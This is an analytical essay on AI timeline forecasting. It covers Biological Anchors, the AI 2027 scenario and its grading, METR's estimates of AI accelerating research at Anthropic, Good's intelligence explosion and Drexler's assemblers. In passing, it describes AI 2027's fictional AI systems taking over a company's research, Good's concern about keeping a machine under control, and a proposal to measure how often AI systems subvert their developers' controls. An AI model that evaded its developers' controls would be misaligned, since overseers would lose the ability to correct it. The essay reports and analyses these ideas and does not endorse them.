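The core of Cotra's method is a division. Suppose that training the AI would take *R* operations with present methods, that the largest training run so far used *C*, and that "effective computation" grows by a factor of *g* each year. Effective computation is the number of operations, adjusted for how efficiently developers use them. The wait is then

log(*R*/*C*) / log(*g*) years.

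The hard part is estimating *R*, since nobody has trained such AI. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's explainer on Astral Codex Ten, describes how Cotra did it. She estimated how much computation a human brain does, then how much training a neural network of that size would need. The answer depends heavily on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Each round of feedback uses 3,600 times as much computation if it takes an hour instead of a second. Cotra did the calculation for several horizons, from seconds to years. She also added some stranger anchors, such as the computation done by the brains of every animal in evolutionary history, and took a weighted average.

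To calculate *g*, she multiplied the growth in what companies would spend, the fall in the price of computation, and algorithmic progress (finding methods that achieve the same result with fewer operations).

GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Alexander estimates that AGI would take roughly twelve orders of magnitude more, a factor of a trillion. If effective computation grew 3.6-fold every year, closing that gap would take 12/log₁₀(3.6), or about 22 years, and AGI would arrive around 2042. Cotra's own median was later, in the early 2050s, partly because she expected growth to slow. In 2023, Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

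### The parameter that failed

Alexander revisited the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He relies on a report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs that Cotra and Davidson used with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The table shows the forecast and actual annual growth of each input. The 2.8 is the forecast total divided by the forecast for algorithms, and the last row applies the formula above.

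| | Forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective computation | 3.6× | 10.7× |
| Years to grow a trillion-fold | 22 | 12 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the error on a log scale. The forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close, which is impressive, since few people in 2020 expected companies to build data centres on today's scale. Cotra also ignored the possibility that training runs would get longer. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version, the model gave AGI in 2030.

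Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on one study of how much computation was needed to match the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She suspected that progress would be slower on a harder and less well-defined task, and lowered the figure to 1.3. Later research found that it was faster, because developers had already made the easy improvements on AlexNet's task, while methods for the most advanced models still had a lot of room to improve. But the adjustment was only a small part of the problem, since using the study's own figure shortens the formula's result from 22 years to 18.

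Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the warning at the time and complained that an elaborate model could depend on one or two inputs that its author had mostly guessed. That criticism has held up better than the many jokes about the evolutionary anchor. At the growth rate Epoch measured, even a thousandfold error in *R* would move the date by only three years.

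A model with such uncertain inputs should give a wide range of dates, and Cotra's range was too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander now considers typical. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, had objected that she entered important quantities as single values. If she had instead given equal chances to algorithmic gains of 1.3x, 1.7x and 3.0x a year, the formula would have given waits of about 22, 18 and 13 years, and an early date would have had a one-in-three chance.

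A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had shaped the conclusion. If Cotra had entered a higher figure for algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she might have changed something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had only one suitable study to work from, and that most of her other inputs were right. The commenter answered that Cotra had room to adjust, since she later shortened her timeline by changing about five other things. Neither can show what she would have done, but when a model has many loosely constrained inputs, its author can adjust them to reach a comfortable date without realizing it.

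Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method because he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* objected that he was attacking assumptions the report did not make, and that an estimate of computation is not the same as an overall timeline. No new approach of the kind he expected has appeared, but he also thought AGI would come before 2050 in any case, and Alexander agrees with him on that.

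Alexander calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late, but AGI has not arrived, so he is comparing one forecast with another. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would find a date around 2050 reasonable, at least under the institute's demanding definition. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he has a stake in early dates. However, Epoch measured the growth rates, and the model understated them regardless of when AGI arrives. People could discover this error only because the model's inputs were published.

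### How a team wrote *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research. During 2027, the systems go from automating all coding to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. Another author, Eli Lifland, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme, so the team had skill in short-range forecasting.

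They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started over. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than a hundred readers. After finishing a grim ending, they wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it readable.

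Kokotajlo's median for the start of the rapid takeoff was 2027 when the project began, but 2028 by the time the scenario came out. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Other team members had medians from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

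The most likely year often comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%.

Writing a scenario one stage at a time, from the present forwards, also tends to make events happen too fast. Suppose a plot has ten stages, and each has an 80% chance of taking three months and a 20% chance of taking a year. A writer who always chooses the more likely duration finishes in 30 months, but the average is 48. Although each stage will probably take three months, at least one of the ten will usually take a year.

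### The timelines model and a wrong curve

AI 2027 supported its dates with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can handle to the length that such a coder would need to handle. A simulation repeatedly drew values for the uncertain inputs from ranges and recorded the resulting dates. In some runs task length doubled at a steady pace, and in others each doubling took about 10% less time than the one before.

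The blogger titotal criticized this model in June 2025, mainly for its accelerating curve, which he thought had little support in theory and fitted the past data badly. The curve also makes the starting point matter very little. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months. Suppose AI can now do 15-minute tasks and needs to reach 2,000 hours, about a working year. The accelerating curve gets there in 37 months. If AI could manage only 15-second tasks today, it would get there in 43 months, only half a year later. With steady five-month doublings, the same change would add two and a half years.

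The criticism of the model is sound, but it does not show that progress won't accelerate. It might, since each doubling could get easier once an AI has learned to recover from its own mistakes. But a forecaster who relies on the accelerating curve has mostly assumed the date. Lifland did not fully trust the model's output either. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, while Lifland's own median was 2030 because he allowed for errors he hadn't thought of.

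titotal also complained that a graph the team had circulated did not show a curve from the model. The authors admit that it contained an error, and it affects how the forecast looks now. Lifland and Kokotajlo compare METR's measurements with both versions. Task length has grown at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027. The same data therefore make *AI 2027* look either about 50% too fast or right on schedule.

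By August 2026 the team preferred another method, simple enough to check by hand. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. The method forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. This is slightly easier to achieve than the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

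The least certain input is the present value of uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from an experiment by METR, as roughly the lowest plausible figure, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in a survey. In the same formula, 1.04 gives the spring of 2030 and 4 gives the autumn of 2027. The forecast therefore shifts by two and a half years depending on the estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers today, even though that seems possible to measure directly.

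### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. For each numerical prediction, they calculated the actual rate of change relative to the predicted rate, so that 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They then averaged over categories, got figures between 58% and 66%, and estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In July, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%. The table gives some of the best and worst predictions.

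| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Leading company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (72% at the start) | 85% | 74.5% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, AI improved by only 2.5 points, when AI 2027 had predicted 13. AI 2027 also overestimated how much AI speeds up research. The blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the team's own estimate, this speedup had reached only 17% of the predicted level. It argues that the average grade mostly reflects test scores and data-centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in practice. That is a fair objection to the average, but revenue, which depends on customers finding AI useful, has since passed the prediction.

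The authors judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. AI agents appeared in mid-2025 as personal assistants that few people used, and coding agents began to change programmers' work. But some of these predictions were easy. The authors say this themselves about a passage on training methods, which was already true when they published it. A clearer miss was the prediction that China would pool its AI companies' efforts in mid-2026. By August of that year, the authors had seen no sign of this.

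*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, came to a similar view of the early predictions. It found that nearly everything the scenario predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, about one month late. Over only six months, a one-month delay means progress ran at roughly 80% of the predicted pace.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths in AI 2027 with what OpenAI and Google measure when their own staff give work to AI. At 80% success, the scenario's figures were 111 times OpenAI's and 114 times Google's. These results are compatible with the score of 1.04 because the two comparisons use different tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can judge whether the AI succeeded, whereas a task inside a company may be badly specified or impossible. AI 2027 therefore predicted the test results roughly correctly, but its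 story also requires success on the test to carry over to real research, and Naam's figures are good evidence that much of it doesn't.

### Revisions in both directions

The authors' timelines got longer during 2025 and shorter again in 2026. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the automated coder an even chance of existing. The first two rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

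| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April they gave several reasons, including new METR measurements showing task length doubling about every four months. Kokotajlo also cut the task length that an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is harder for others to check because it lowers the requirement for an automated coder and doesn't measure how fast AI is approaching it.

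The largest revision came in November, after METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

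Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, write that a speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In their previous forecasts, published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster among them, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. By this they mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

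### How firm is the 1.7?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what such a speed-up would require. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs, whose growth AI has not sped up, so doubling the pace of progress requires better methods to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computation, tripling it with the same computers takes nine times the labour. After also allowing for the easiest discoveries running out, she concludes that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, compared with the staff's own informal estimate of 12 times.

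That agreement is weaker than it looks. The 12 comes from Slack polls that employees answered with emoji. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, first accepted METR's findings but later changed his mind. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up only 40% of the team's staff to keep the latest models rather than go back to an older one. Tadepalli estimates that this implies a speed-up of 1.3 in their work and only about 1.1 in overall progress. These researchers work at OpenAI, not Anthropic, but a difference between two similar companies is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.3 and 12.

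Tadepalli thinks extra computation for experiments explains much of the rest. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but he notes that it did not rule out growth in computation for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computation, and doubling the amount for experiments would by itself speed up progress by a factor of about 1.24.

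*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts by the blogger who had criticised Biological Anchors, offers another explanation for the timing. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited AI agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed only in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit a year later. METR estimates a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, and applying its 80% figure to that gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.3 times.

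METR's staff had evidence that their critics lack. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Their view that AI is the main cause therefore deserves some weight. It is still a judgement, though, and they say they would not be surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The public figures support some acceleration at Anthropic, but they are too weak to justify using 1.7 in a forecast that depends on that number.

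### What the revisions reveal

When forecast dates move years later and then earlier again, sceptics take this as a sign that the model contains no information. The forecasters say they are following the evidence and had promised to revise in both directions. Revising a forecast is not in itself a fault, since a forecaster who never changed her mind would be ignoring new evidence.

We can check whether a forecaster changes her forecast too much by adding up the squares of her changes in probability. If she starts at *p* and updates correctly, the total should average *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question resolves. For someone who starts at 50%, that is 0.25. Going from 50% to 35%, back to 50% and then to 80% adds up to about 0.14, which is unremarkable. Someone who starts at 20% and swings to 80% and back twice in a year has a total of 1.44, nine times the expected 0.16, and is reacting to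 noise.

By this standard the revisions up to August look reasonable. Kokotajlo's 80% range for the automated coder still ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070, so moving a median by a year or two was consistent with their stated uncertainty. Ranges that wide also mean they had not learned very much from the model.

The evidence from November is harder to reconcile with the model. Suppose an observer had been 80% sure that Kokotajlo's version of the model was sound, and gave a speed-up this large a 4% chance if it was sound and a 30% chance if it was not. Once she accepts METR's figure, her confidence in the model should fall to about 35% (0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3)). The authors accept that something was wrong and discuss several explanations, but say they could not reach a strong conclusion.

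One of their new forecasts nevertheless comes from the same model. They kept only the simulated histories in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, and half of these reach the superhuman researcher by February 2027. But these histories come from the extreme edge of the model's predictions, where there is little reason to trust it. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They also used simpler methods, most of which point to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

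The methods agree fairly well, but they did in August too. Three ways of forecasting the automated coder then gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him as a reason for more confidence. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the authors concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The surprise still came within three months. Several of the November methods rely on METR's estimate or on self-reports from Anthropic's staff, so one mistake could affect many of them.

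Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year, and thinks anyone who made a big revision had made a mistake earlier. Tadepalli worries that people shorten their timelines more readily than they lengthen them. He points to Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 4 models caught up with Anthropic's public ones although its own figures for automated research look more like OpenAI's. He takes this as evidence that AI's help with research does not yet determine which company leads, but few people lengthened their timelines because of it. The authors could answer him by saying in advance which results would move their dates later, and by how much, as Tetlock and colleagues proposed that rival camps do.

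### The price of detail

Each detail added to a scenario makes the whole less likely. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more likely, because names, dates and motives make it easier to picture than a bare claim. *AI 2027* is fully subject to this conjunction problem, since it makes far more than ten claims.

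The steps in a good scenario depend on one another, though. If the first of ten steps has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 50% chance. Even if the full scenario is unlikely, its outcome may not be, because other sequences of events could lead to it. For instance, China might never pool its AI companies' efforts, and OpenBrain's real counterpart could still automate its research. A critic who multiplies the steps' probabilities together shows that events are unlikely to follow the scenario exactly, but AI 2027 never claimed they would. It is a worse mistake to think superintelligence in 2027 is likely just because the scenario is so convincing.

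AI 2027 defends its detail on other grounds. It describes the task as impossible, like predicting how a third world war would go, but still worth attempting, much as armed forces rehearse a conflict over Taiwan. Working through the whole scenario makes its authors notice questions they would otherwise have missed. It also gives other people something to check. If the forecast had been only "AGI 2027", nobody could have calculated a pace of 65% or 75%, and Naam could not have found his factor of 111.

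But people can check only the ordinary predictions early, such as those about revenue, test scores and data centres. A scenario could get all of these right and still be wrong about the takeoff, which comes at the end and is why most people read the scenario.

### Two other scenarios, and who does the grading

*AI 2027* received attention partly because of an earlier success. In 2021 Kokotajlo had published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast. He and his co-authors credit it with anticipating step-by-step reasoning, the use of more computation while a model answers, sweeping controls on chip exports, and $100 million training runs, all more than a year before ChatGPT. They also say that it got many things wrong. It gave a large role to AI propaganda, which one of them has since acknowledged "hasn't been as effective as feared", according to Second Thoughts.

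Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, using a method closer to that of Biological Anchors. He expected computation and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold combined, and concluded that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Epoch measured combined growth of 10.7 times a year, which is very close to his estimate, while Cotra's figures gave 3.6. His accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because he had four more years of data than she did. It is too early to judge some of his bolder claims, such as that the US government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028.

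Famous successes like these raise the same selection problem as Rutherford's famous failure. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021. If two hundred of them had written scenarios and each had a 1% chance of doing well by luck, about two would look gifted now, and people would quote those two. Kokotajlo's second scenario is better evidence of his skill than his first, because readers already knew to watch him. Its numerical predictions have so far run ahead of actual progress, though by less than most people expected in 2025.

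*AI 2027* has also been graded mostly by its own authors. In February they made at least one choice that lowered their score. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given 75%, with a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing capacity, so they averaged over categories and reported 65%. In August they dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, and reported a pace of 70–90%. Dropping them is defensible because recent data are a better guide to the present pace, but it also removed the SWE-bench result, one of their worst. Unless someone scores the original predictions again by the original rule, readers can't tell how much of the rise came from AI progress and how much from the change in which predictions were counted.

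## What speculation can teach when its dates are wrong

If superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about the prediction that made it famous, but its readers may still have learned something. A speculation is useful, whatever its accuracy, if it leads people to true beliefs, good questions or tests that they would otherwise have missed. It deserves little credit for an idea that everyone was about to have anyway, and any false beliefs and wasted effort it caused count against it. By this standard, a correct prediction can be nearly useless. For example, the bare forecast "AGI 2027" wouldn't help anyone understand AI better, even if AGI arrived that year.

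Some people speculate to raise a possibility, and others to find out which assumptions they disagree about or what they should measure. Planners speculate to prepare for more than one future. A speculation can serve one of these purposes well and fail at the rest.

### Speculating ahead of the evidence

Isaac Newton's motto *hypotheses non fingo*, "I feign no hypotheses", stands for the strict view that scientists should never go beyond their evidence. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell, and later Karl Popper, allowed speculation if scientists then tested it, while Paul Feyerabend wanted no constraints at all. Schindler describes these positions in *Speculation*, a review of a book by the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who rejects all three.

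Achinstein says that people speculate when they introduce an assumption to explain or predict something without knowing that there is evidence for it. He dismisses the strict rule against speculation because even Newton broke it. That doesn't show the rule is bad, since Newton might have done better by obeying it. But Haufe (2019), in *Speculation*, a review of Achinstein's book, notes that historians have traced a steady flow of speculation leading up to major advances in science and mathematics.

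Achinstein complains that Whewell and Popper don't say when a speculation has to be tested. This is a serious gap in the case of AGI, because someone who speculates in 2026 about the year 2050 can promise a test 24 years away. Achinstein concludes that the right standards depend on the speculator's aims and knowledge but, as Schindler points out, he never says clearly what those standards are. His view therefore allows people to speculate about AGI but gives critics few clear standards for judging their speculations.

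Some speculations are useful even though nobody believes them. In 1855 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell treated magnetic lines of force as the flow of an imaginary fluid so that he could study them with the mathematics of fluids. Achinstein counts this as a kind of speculation. Haufe objects that asking for evidence of Maxwell's fluid is like asking for evidence that Hamlet was of noble birth. OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, is imaginary in the same way, and its nonexistence is no objection to the scenario. But Maxwell borrowed mathematics that already worked elsewhere, and scenario writers have no equally reliable rules for working out what their imaginary company would do next.

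Currie argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that some subjects need more speculation than others. He calls a search "cold" when researchers methodically try ideas close to what they already believe, and "hot" when they jump to distant ones. Cold searches work well where past results are a good guide, but they are a poor way to study how new technology might end humanity, because such an event has no precedent and researchers don't know which dangers to consider. Yet scientific careers reward cold searching. Young researchers need the approval of established ones to publish and get funding, and only 3 or 4% of British doctoral students will get a permanent university post, so few can risk pursuing an odd idea.

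In one of Currie's examples, palaeontologists had for more than a century divided dinosaurs into two main groups by hip shape. In 2017 a new analysis produced a different family tree, and critics who reworked the data could not confidently re-establish the old one. Currie leaves open which tree is right. Either way, palaeontologists can now pursue explanations that the old tree had ruled out.

Currie's argument supports having some people search widely, but it doesn't support any particular idea they find. It also applies to the research community as a whole, which can cover a wide range of ideas even when its members are cautious, as long as they start from very different places. Fifty bold researchers who all write about the same kind of AI takeoff cover very little.

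### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, based *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

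organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good includes his date. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. If he meant 60%, his Brier penalty is 0.36, somewhat worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. He did better on the design. He believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks. He also expected his own theory of how brain cells work together to explain part of the machine's behaviour, and AI developers don't use that theory.

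He added a condition that people often leave out when they quote him. flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* gives the longer passage, in which the machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people seldom made this point outside science fiction. He helped bring the problem of controlling such a machine to scientists' attention, but by his own account he didn't discover it.

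His argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that he implicitly assumed the step could be repeated, with one AI creating a second, the second a third, and so on. Even if every machine designs a better one, the improvements may shrink. Suppose the second machine is 20% more intelligent than the first, the third is 10% more intelligent than the second, and each later improvement is half the size of the one before. The machines would keep improving, but none would ever be 1.5 times as intelligent as the first. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet expect something like this, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

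### Measuring the feedback loop

Economists can now say what would have to be true for Good to be right. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. Better algorithms affect the search for further ones in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, so that it helps more with the search. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

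*a* + *b* × *c* > 1,

where *a* is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms improve by 1% and AI's help stays the same, *b* is the percentage by which that improvement raises AI's capability, and *c* is the percentage by which 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery.

Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up discovery by only 0.8%, and the growth rate falls. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *c* rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises. These numbers are invented, but they show why Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. AI helps to improve AI in both cases, but only the second leads to an explosion, and only if the total stays above 1.

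Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate with real data. They measured capability on an index from Epoch AI, and calculated that each additional point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since companies introduced coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9%. But that percentage seems to be rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

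The 9% depends on AI engineers' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them. Such estimates are weak evidence, as METR (2026) explained in a May review of an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey. METR criticized the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. The true figure is below 9% if engineers overstate the help they get, though the current figure could be higher if the newest models help more than the older ones in the data.

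*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if AI did all AI research. The outcome would depend on a ratio, *r*, which is above 1 if the growing supply of automated researchers outpaces the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

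The need for experiments may well be another obstacle. Researchers have to test their ideas on computers, and if bigger models require proportionally bigger experiments, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. Large training runs can also take three months or more, however quickly an AI thinks of the next improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, say that the evidence is preliminary and mixed. Their estimates of *r* don't contradict the 9%, because AI does only part of the research today.

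Measurements so far support the first half of Good's argument, that AI can help people build better AI. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI. If that is right, the help can be large, although critics dispute AI's share of the credit. The estimate still wouldn't show that the acceleration could sustain itself, because AI companies also keep adding computers. Good was also writing about a machine that surpasses people at everything, and his claims about what it would do remain untested because nobody has built one.

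It is harder to say how much credit Good deserves. AI companies would have measured their programmers' productivity without him, because programmers are expensive. But comparing that productivity with a threshold matters mainly to people who are worried about an explosion, and they took the idea from him or from writers he influenced. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose other measures that a company would be less likely to collect for its own purposes, such as how often AI systems subvert their developers' controls and whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. They also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than people.

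A speculation can direct people to the wrong measurement, though. AI could improve quickly at the well-defined tasks that speed up AI research without improving much at other work, a possibility that Cunningham and colleagues build into their analysis. Someone who watched only the research measures would then expect changes in the economy that didn't come. It also took about sixty years before anyone could measure the loop Good described, so anyone who judged his paper in 1975 by the tests it had produced would have called it idle speculation.

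### Drexler's assemblers

Good's idea became measurable because companies built AI that could do part of what he described. The American engineer Eric Drexler's best-known idea has not become measurable in this way. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he described "assemblers", molecular machines that would put atoms in place to build things, including copies of themselves. He cited living cells as proof that molecular machines can exist. He warned that self-copying machines might escape control and destroy the biosphere, a disaster that people came to call "grey goo".

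The chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to handle individual atoms. Drexler answered that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. Neither man persuaded the other, and forty years after the book nobody has built an assembler.

The warning misled people as well. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, wrote that molecular factories would not need free-ranging machines that copy themselves. The public had learned to fear a design that its inventor considered unnecessary. Nobody has proved assemblers impossible, as Drexler could fairly say, but the same is true of countless other ideas, and people have time to investigate only a few. Researchers had little to check on the way to an assembler, whereas they can measure even an AI that does only a tenth of a researcher's work.

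### Asking how hard it would be to build

AI has brought molecular nanotechnology back into the discussion. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's view that a large population of superhuman AI agents would likely develop the technology, or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light, after a year or two. Epoch AI divides the claim in two. It finds the first part, that AI will greatly surpass human experts soon after it automates AI research, quite plausible. Hardly anyone has examined the second part, that a shortage of excellent workers is the main thing holding these technologies back.

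The time experiments take can matter more than how fast an AI thinks. Suppose a new technology would take people ten years to develop, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would cut the four years to about two weeks, but the project would still take about six years. If the experiments needed only six months, the same AI would finish in a little over six months. Two people who agree about the AI could therefore expect the technology at very different times because they disagree about how long the experiments will take.

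Epoch AI wants some researchers to choose one technology, define it precisely, state what they assume about the AI, and estimate how long the work would take or what resources it would need. The only public example it could think of was Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with plenty of robot labour. Binder found that the system could double in size on a timescale of weeks.

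Engineers have worked out distant technologies on paper before. In 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. He could tell which fuel to use without knowing when anyone would build the rocket. His equation gives a rocket's gain in speed as its exhaust speed multiplied by the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its final mass. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres a second, roughly what liquid hydrogen and oxygen can provide, the rocket must start about 16 times as heavy as it finishes. With 1 kilometre a second, closer to what gunpowder gives, it must start more than 70,000 times as heavy.

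Epoch AI also mentions Arthur C. Clarke, who proposed communications satellites about 19 years early, and admits that it picked both examples because they succeeded. A fairer list would also include designs that nobody has built, such as Drexler's assemblers. Tsiolkovsky relied on well-established physics and a short calculation, so others could check his main conclusion at once. A design for an assembler depends on many chemical steps that nobody has tried, and an error in any of them could make the design unworkable. A study of what AI could do with nanotechnology would depend on both those steps and guesses about the AI.

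Such a study could still show people where they disagree. If a billion AIs as able as the best human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter AIs could too, and we can conclude this without knowing how the smarter ones think. If the expert-level AIs would fail, then anyone who still expects AI to build the technology has to explain what smarter AIs would do differently.

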